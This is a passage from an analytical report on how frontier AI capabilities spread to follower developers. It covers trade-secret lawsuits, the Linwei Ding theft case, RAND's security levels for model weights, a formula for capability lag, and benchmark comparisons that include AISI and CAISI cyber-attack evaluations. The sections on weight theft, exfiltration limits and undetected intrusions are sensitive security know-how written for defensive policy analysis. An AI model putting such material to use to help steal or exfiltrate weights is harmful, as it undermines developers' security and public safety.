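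xAI's success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the order had kept him out of the company, xAI couldn't plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his files.

xAI's revised complaint focused on Li's presentation. Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026 and didn't allow another attempt, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage its own employees from leaving. xAI opposed the request and appealed the dismissal. In its August brief, xAI argues that the ruling gives bad actors "a roadmap" for avoiding liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). No court has decided whether OpenAI used any xAI secret, because Lin dismissed the case before xAI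 could demand OpenAI's internal records.

Those records would matter because outsiders can rarely tell what went into a model. Beck Reed Riden contrasts this with a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, convinced a judge that a former executive's start-up had probably used its code. Part of the evidence was that the start-up demonstrated advanced driving skills only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said it was impossible to develop such skills independently in that time. A similar argument would be weaker for language models, because several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and most of them presumably stole nothing.

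Suing an individual seems to work better than suing a company. Li lost his new job within weeks, while OpenAI has so far won at every stage of the litigation. An engineer who sees this has a strong reason not to copy files, but can still bring years of experience to a new employer.

### Apple and OpenAI

Mondaq summarises another suit, which Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, its former vice-president and now OpenAI's head of hardware, told job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews. It also alleges that the engineer Chang Liu kept his work laptop and used it to download confidential files. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations.

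OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, claiming that Apple rehired an employee who had spent six months at OpenAI and had taken documents about a planned device. OpenAI says 400 people have moved there from Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

The dispute shows how many people a rich developer can recruit from a single company, and that an employee who returns can bring information back. It concerns consumer devices, however, so it is not evidence that training methods leak. The alleged secrets are parts and design files, which are easier to trace than advice about training a model.

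### Who gains from hiring

Hiring helps followers most when they lack one specific piece of know-how and have the resources to use it. Meta had plenty of chips in 2025, so its recruitment campaign is a good test of what highly paid engineers can add. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the campaign's outcome open.

But leaders also recruit from followers, universities and start-ups such as Thinking Machines, and they can usually offer higher pay and more chips. Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral and from universities to the companies with the most compute.

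In the invented example for the model of a constant lag, the gap settled at 20 points. If new recruits help the follower close an eighth of the gap each month instead of a tenth, the gap shrinks to 16 points. If the leader's own recruits then raise its monthly gain from 5 points to 5.5, while the follower's own gain stays at 3, the gap returns to (5.5 − 3)/0.125, or 20 points.

A follower with few chips can use only part of what a new engineer knows. Advice about filtering data works on a small cluster, but experience of keeping 100,000 chips running together doesn't help a company with 1,000. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, so a follower with few chips gains less from them.

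GPT-3's costs show the limit of what a follower can gain by hiring a leader's engineers. A follower with a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget would have had $4.9 million. Even if the engineers it hired had remembered every result, allowing it to skip all the experiments, it could have paid for only 40 percent of the $12 million final run. Better methods could have made up the difference later, but by then OpenAI would have moved on. Epoch AI likewise doubts that copied know-how can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

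Mobility therefore spreads existing capabilities much more than it closes the gap with the leaders. It is probably the main way unpublished details travel between Californian companies, as Pilz and colleagues thought, because thousands of engineers there can change jobs freely. For Chinese developers, the 2025 essay that ranked job changes last may be more accurate. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with staff trained largely in China, and the American accusations against its peers mostly concern distillation.

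## Espionage and stolen models

Engineers who change jobs can lawfully take their skills to a rival but not their employer's files, whereas theft can give the rival those files and possibly a finished model. Stolen material can be useful within days or only after years, depending on whether it is model weights, algorithmic secrets, or designs for chips and data centres.

### Weights, methods and designs

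Stolen weights are useful almost at once. The thief needs chips to run the model and has to know its architecture. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of four servers with eight H100s each, and those 32 GPUs cost about $2,100 a day at October's rental price. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Serving millions of customers would still take as many chips as a leading developer has.

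The commercial value of stolen weights falls quickly. RAND cites a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a follower with good methods could train an equally capable model one year later for about $20 million, and two years later for about $2 million. The danger lasts longer, because a model that could help someone make a weapon when it was stolen can still do so years later.

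Stolen methods help a follower build its next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much more useful. Someone who had stolen the technique before publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, even though the theft would not have given them a model.

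A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a training recipe, but one who lacks them might sell it to a better-funded buyer. Methods for the later stages of training, or for running a model, are often cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open-weight model. How long a method stays valuable depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this can take from weeks to years.

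Stolen designs for chips and data centres probably take the longest to benefit a thief. Making the chips still requires an advanced factory, and US export rules make it hard for Chinese companies to find one. The software that makes thousands of chips work together may be more useful, since a follower could adapt it to chips it already owns.

The model of a constant lag helps to compare the theft of weights with the theft of methods. In its invented example, diffusion closes a tenth of the gap each month, and the gap settles at 20 points. Suppose the follower steals the leader's best weights and can build on them, so that the gap drops to zero. It then has nothing left to copy, and the leader pulls away again. After t months the gap is

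20 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

Half of the gap returns within seven months of the model's theft, and 92 percent after two years. If the follower instead steals methods that raise its own gain from 3 points a month to 4, while the leader gains 5, the gap shrinks to 10 points and stays there as long as the methods keep their value. A follower could also stay close by stealing every new model, but it would have to succeed repeatedly.

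### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023 and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* mentions more than 500 files, but prosecutors raised the figure to more than 1,000 in their 2025 indictment.

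Google had developed some of the chip designs to get ahead of Amazon and Microsoft and to rely less on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A follower with the same designs could in principle also have relied less on Nvidia, which matters more to a Chinese company than to Google.

Ding seems to have got much further in copying the files than in using them. Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he joined its investor meetings in late 2022. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Mint describes pitches and plans, but no working cluster.

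In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

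On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard range for his case was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that less than two weeks earlier he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

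The case is good evidence that one employee can take valuable files from a company with an experienced security team over the course of a year. It provides only weak evidence that such files help a rival catch up, and little evidence of how well Google protects its model weights.

### An intrusion and two leaks

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The discussions may have contained useful methods, but outsiders can't tell which ones or whether anyone used them.

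RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and about a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's data centre. Once copies were online, neither company could get them back. LLaMA's leak mattered less after July 2023, when Meta released the more capable Llama 2 for anyone to download. A developer that never hands out its weights can't lose them this way, so the leaks are a poor guide to how easily someone could steal a model kept on its developer's own servers.

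### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual criminals, or skilled groups making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
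| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations to which such a state gives priority |

The levels are a rough guide, and experts agreed much less about the highest levels than the lowest. Some told RAND that level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

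At the higher levels, developers can use the size of the weights to slow a theft by physically limiting how fast data leaves a protected area. At one megabyte a second, 2 terabytes would take 23 days to leave, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens of ordinary answers every second. Experts disagreed sharply over whether such limits work and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

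A limit like this doesn't protect a method that fits into a few lines of code or can be explained in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose a separate set of five levels for methods, which rely mainly on dividing research into compartments so that few people know everything. A developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

Developers have not made public which of RAND's security levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fall short even of level 2.

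Anthropic has said more than most developers about its security aims. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that under the original 2023 policy, a model that passed certain capability thresholds would trigger stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights. The third version, adopted in 2026, requires protection against insiders, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's level 4. This recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached that level.

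Level 5 is still a plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements, published in March on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The aim is for developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The requirements are designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. According to the draft, current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, which chipmakers need years to develop.

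### What an undetected theft would look like

A state agency that had stolen a frontier model would probably run it on its own computers and tell nobody. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. The victim may not know either, since most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

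A lack of public cases therefore means different things for different thieves. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that the public would hear about one such theft in ten. If the public hears nothing, the chance falls only to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8),

or about 18 percent. Criminals would be more likely to sell or publish the weights. If the public would hear about eight of their thefts in ten, the same silence would lower the chance from 20 percent to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is probably real.

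A company that sold access to a stolen model would be more likely to be caught than a state agency, because users might notice that its answers resembled those of the leader's model. But a model distilled from the leader's answers would also resemble the leader's model, so an outsider might not be able to tell whether the company's model was stolen or distilled.

Followers' behaviour is slightly better evidence. Anonymous sources told Reuters that account blocks slowed down Moonshot and Z.ai. If the two companies had secretly held the weights of a leading American model, they could have generated as many answers from it as their chips allowed, and the blocks would hardly have slowed them down. This suggests that they were not using stolen weights of comparable quality, though an intelligence agency could have some without sharing them.

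### Whether followers need to steal

Leads would erode even without further theft. Meta reproduced GPT-3 from a published paper, academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 from an outline, and DeepSeek built a rival to o1 within months of its announcement. Hiring and distillation can supply much of what a paper leaves out. Together, these routes would spread most capabilities that developers sell to the public.

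Theft matters more when a leader keeps a model to itself, because followers can't distil a model they have no access to and may not even know what it can do. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to automating its own AI research to restrict access in this way, because using the model internally could become more valuable than selling it. A state would then have a strong reason to steal the weights. Restricting access therefore blocks the easiest routes to a capability but makes the model a more attractive target, so its effectiveness depends on how well the model is secured.

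Stolen weights would also help careless actors most. A rich competitor can often train a similar model a little later, but a group with a few servers and no research staff can't. Few such groups could defeat level 3 or 4 security today. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on both RAND reports, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, and proposes a national programme to reach level 5.

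### The price of strict security

The lower levels are mostly good practice for any company with valuable secrets. Level 3 costs more, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it to what defence contractors already do. The hard choice concerns levels 4 and 5.

To protect research methods, level 4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish, and a duty to report certain relationships. At level 5, staff could not do sensitive work from home and might have to live on site. Nobody could work across the most sensitive compartments, which is a problem because researchers in this field often combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strict security was necessary against top states and very expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

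The draft standard for level 5 might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because it confines each protected area for weights to a single building and requires larger transfers between areas to travel on encrypted physical media.

Strict security can shrink the lead it is meant to protect, because it also slows the leader. In the invented example, the leader is four months ahead and advances 5 points a month. If strict security slows it to 4.5, diffusion has to fall from 10 percent of the gap a month to about 8.3 percent to keep the lead at four months. Security that stops thieves but leaves hiring and publication untouched might not reduce diffusion that much. The slowdown matters less to a developer that mainly wants to delay a dangerous capability, since a slower leader also gives followers less to copy.

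Strict security would also make outside checks harder. Independent researchers who wanted to examine a model closely would need to be vetted and to work inside the protected area, and the developer would largely decide whom to admit. Publication reviews can stop staff from revealing a training recipe, but they can also stop staff from revealing that a model is unsafe.

Recruitment may be the most awkward problem, because engineers who dislike the restrictions can move to a competitor. Intensive vetting would also be harder on foreign researchers, on whom American developers rely heavily. If only one developer adopted such rules, it could lose more secrets through resignations than it protected from theft. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules to the few people who handle the weights of the most dangerous models, and much looser rules to everyone else.

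## How far behind followers are and why leaders may stay ahead

Researchers measure how far behind a follower is by testing its new model and finding when the leaders' best model was equally good. Nobody can work out the lag by adding up the effects of cheaper training, hiring, distillation and theft, because followers use several of these at once. Most researchers compare open-weight models with the closed models of American developers. By 2026 nearly all of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the results are also a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

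Most measured lags for 2026 are between four and eight months. The answer depends on the tests and on what counts as a match.

### Lags on general tests

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the ECI, its combined benchmark score, was 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B tied with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

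For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To judge this, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. The test favors followers because an open-weight model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When the researchers required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

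This method also starts counting the lag late, from the last day the leaders were at a given level rather than the day they first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, just above the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier. The count leaves out the time when GPT-5 was still the leading model.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8-point gap is about seven months of progress, which gives a third estimate of the lag. Chinese models have also lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That average is longer than the average for open-weight models over a similar period, probably because it leaves out Meta's models.

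### Tests that developers have not seen

Private benchmarks are harder for developers to prepare for than public ones. A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each score, in steps of about 5 percentage points. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. If the private figure is right, public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half. Part of the difference may come from how the models are hosted. To protect their questions, people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

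The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, avoided that problem by running DeepSeek's V4 Pro on GPUs it rented itself. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On tests CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI found almost no gap in competition mathematics, where V4 Pro solved 97 percent of one set of problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. The gap was large on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent.

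CAISI is part of a government that is trying to hold Chinese developers back, which is a reason to check its work. But it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark, so its test setup probably didn't accidentally lower the model's performance.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's most recent models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI rated it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

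### Lags on cyber tasks

Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

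On AISI's set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as the best of five months earlier. AISI also tested models on long attacks against simulated company networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has around 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

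V4 Pro did worse on the simulated network than the headline range implies. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. So V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can get stuck either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

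Other measurements agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on an index of cyber benchmarks in October 2026. Lyptus Research compared models by how long their hacking tasks would take a person and estimated a lag of 5.7 months, The Decoder reports.

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model in July, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's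 code into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

K3's published scores could still be accurate. Hacking may be one of its weaker subjects, and it did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. But someone who read only the published scores would have concluded that the cyber gap had nearly closed.

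A sudden jump by a leader can also make an average lag misleading. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. A follower that stays six or seven months behind the trend would reach that level 13 or 14 months after Mythos Preview's release. AISI warns that it can't predict from its own results whether open-weight models will repeat that jump on the usual schedule.

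### Matching an old model and matching the best one

Another approach is to time how long followers take to match one famous model. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) do this with a separate set of benchmarks for each period of AI development. On these tests, DeepSeek's first R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. An updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI announced o1. In the current period, in which models work through long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

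Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time followers need halves with each period, but three periods are little evidence for that. Six months is also well over half of eight and a half months, and GPT-5.2 is at least as fair a target as Opus 4.5 because it did better on the team's own tests.

The same follower's lag can vary widely depending on which model it is compared with. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost the same score, but GPT-5 came out three and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore less than five months behind Opus 4.5 but more than eight months behind GPT-5.

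Neither figure means that Moonshot had caught up. When K2.6 came out, the best closed model on the index, GPT-5.4 Pro, was six points above it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly eight points. Epoch AI also found that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a lag of the same length now means a larger gap in score.

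| Followers | Tests | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter match | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Analysis of 17 benchmarks |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Analysis of 17 benchmarks |
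| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, partly private | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several subjects, partly private | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from 3.5 months to four, but Epoch changed its method in between, and the difference is well within the first study's margin of error. Six to eight months seems the most sensible estimate for general ability in 2026, since the shorter figures mostly come from public benchmarks or a generous definition of a match.

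### A formula for the lag

A simple model shows what lag to expect from a follower that has less compute and learns new methods late. It needs four numbers:

- R is the leader's compute advantage, so R = 10 means that the leader trains with ten times as much compute.
- s is the delay, in years, before the follower learns the leader's new methods.
- k is the yearly growth in training compute, which is the same for both.
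- a is the yearly growth in software efficiency.

If the leader trains with C operations today, the lag follows in four steps:

1. After t years the leader trains with C × kᵗ operations, and better methods make each of them worth aᵗ of today's. Its effective compute is C × (ka)ᵗ.
2. The follower has less compute and older methods, so its effective compute is (C/R) × kᵗ × aᵗ⁻ˢ.
3. The follower matches the leader of L years ago when (C/R) × kᵗ × aᵗ⁻ˢ = C × (ka)ᵗ⁻ᴸ.
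4. Dividing both sides by C × (ka)ᵗ leaves 1/(R × aˢ) = 1/(ka)ᴸ, and taking logarithms gives

L = (ln R + s × ln a) / (ln k + ln a).

Suppose the leader has ten times a follower's compute, training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows threefold a year. If methods spread at once, the follower's lag, L, is 2.30/2.71, or 0.85 years (about 10 months). If methods take half a year to spread, the lag is about 13 months.

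The lag does not depend on time t, so it stays the same as long as R, s, k and a do. Doubling the leader's compute advantage R from tenfold to twentyfold lengthens the lag by only three months, because the lag depends on the logarithm of R.

Slower progress lengthens the follower's lag even if the leader's relative advantage stays the same. If growth in training compute slows from fivefold to twofold a year for everyone, and the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, the lag grows from 10 months to 15, assuming methods spread instantly. The gap in effective compute is unchanged, but the follower takes longer to cover it because each month brings less progress.

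Here too, the leader could stop work for longer than the lag and still be ahead. In the example with a half-year delay, a follower that copied all the remaining methods but invented nothing would have to make up the tenfold difference by adding compute, which takes 17 months at fivefold growth a year.

### Why the measured lags are shorter

The formula gives a lag of 10 to 13 months, but the measurements mostly give 4 to 8. The threefold software figure is the most likely cause of the discrepancy. Tenfold is the better estimate for catch-up, and it reduces the lag to 7 months if methods spread immediately and 11 months if they take half a year.

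Distillation also helps. If it cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, the leader's advantage falls in practice from 10 to 3.3:

| Leader's advantage in practice | a = 3, s = 0 | a = 3, s = 0.5 | a = 10, s = 0 | a = 10, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 13 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 3.3 times | 5 months | 8 months | 4 months | 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a rough check on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵. CAISI rated the two models as similar, so DeepSeek matched GPT-5 about eight and a half months later with less than a sixth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 15-fold a year. Better methods, distillation or both could explain the difference. However, the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and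 an error of a factor of two in either direction would change the result a lot.

The formula also assumes that every advance comes from a complete training run, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 using the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the stages after the first, very expensive one. A follower that learns a new post-training method can therefore close some of the gap within weeks, without matching the leader's largest runs.

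Measuring by release date also understates the lag, because a leader has a model for some time before the public sees it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released the related model Fable 5. If a leader releases its model four months after finishing it and a follower releases its own after one month, a true lag of ten months looks like seven.

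The remaining difference may come from benchmarks that overstate followers' abilities. The lag of eight to ten months on private tests is close to what the formula gives with tenfold software progress and the full compute disadvantage. The formula is too crude, and its inputs too uncertain, to show how much distillation contributes.

### Making up for ten times less compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a follower could make up for a disadvantage of that size by inventing better methods, copying the leader's, or distilling its models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

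A shortage of chips gives a follower reasons to invent. The follower has to save compute, and it can risk an unusual design more easily than a leader, whose failed run would cost many times as much. DeepSeek, for example, developed the training method GRPO and a way for a model to keep track of earlier text with less memory. But testing new ideas also takes compute, which leaders have more of, and some inventions save more compute in larger runs. Google and OpenAI, which have both had plenty of chips, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

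Leaders can copy followers too, just as they could use published papers and recruits, so Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers enough to close the gap. Distillation is the most promising of the three for followers because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The open model Olmo 3 beat its best rivals of the same size after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training text. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

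One comparison in Epoch AI's own data weakens the argument that more compute keeps leaders ahead. xAI trained Grok 4 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times the estimate for GPT-5. The two models came out a month apart, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Both compute estimates are speculative, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Still, an inefficient leader can apparently waste most of a tenfold compute advantage. The argument is stronger for leaders that use their compute about as well as their followers do.

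The measured gap is about what a tenfold disadvantage in compute would produce. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, ten times the compute with the same methods adds 0.39, and GPT-5 scores 1.05 higher than GPT-4. Those two models are 24 points apart on the ECI, so a tenfold compute advantage should be worth about 9 ECI points. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points. The match may be partly luck, since a smaller compute advantage combined with slower access to methods for followers would produce a similar gap.

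### Faster growth in spending

The steady lag is based on the assumption that the leader's advantage in compute stays constant. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this advantage has been roughly constant and that this is why the gap in capability hasn't changed much either. The gap in training compute alone, however, has grown somewhat.

The gap may grow faster in the next few years. American developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of GPUs, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry limit their Chinese rivals. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, has said that the gap "is actually widening". He has a motive to say so, because his company would benefit from more government support, but chief scientists rarely admit this about their own field.

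Even so, the lag would lengthen slowly. Suppose that each year the leader's training compute grows fivefold, the follower's grows fourfold, and software efficiency grows threefold. The leader's compute advantage then grows by a quarter each year, which adds one month to the lag. If the follower's compute grows only threefold, the lag grows by a little over two months a year.

Conversely, a leader would lose its advantage at a similar pace if it ran short of money or electricity while its followers kept growing. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is much less sure about the longer run, when China may make more advanced chips of its own.

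### Models that leaders keep to themselves

Leading developers don't always release their best models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. The ECI only includes models with enough public test results, so it leaves out some of the leaders' models. If a developer has had a better model in private use for four months, its true lead is up to four months longer than a comparison of released models shows.

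Withholding a model also keeps followers from distilling it, which can lengthen the true lead. But followers have begun to withhold models too. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases, and Meta, once the main American advocate of open weights, has moved in the same direction. If the strongest followers stop publishing their weights, the measured lag of open-weight models will grow even if those followers are catching up.

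### AI systems that speed up research

Leaders may also widen their lead by using their own models for AI research. A developer with more chips can run more copies of the best model, even one it has not released. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. It called this a wildcard that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

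Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained two-fold acceleration. That is evidence against a leader already pulling away by this route, though the company was assessing itself. The finding also doesn't rule out smaller effects, and a leader whose research went 30 percent faster could still extend its lead.

How much a real doubling of the pace of software progress would help the leader depends on whether the new methods leak. In the example with a tenfold compute advantage and a half-year delay, doubling the pace, measured in logarithms, means software efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. If followers still learn every method half a year later, the lag shrinks from 13 months to 11. But the leader's effective compute rises from 17 times the follower's to 30 times, because half a year of missing methods now makes a bigger difference.

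If followers learn none of the new methods and continue at threefold a year, the lag grows by about three and a half months every year. Even then, a follower would eventually reach each of the leader's old levels, but the wait would be longer each time.

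## How earlier technologies spread

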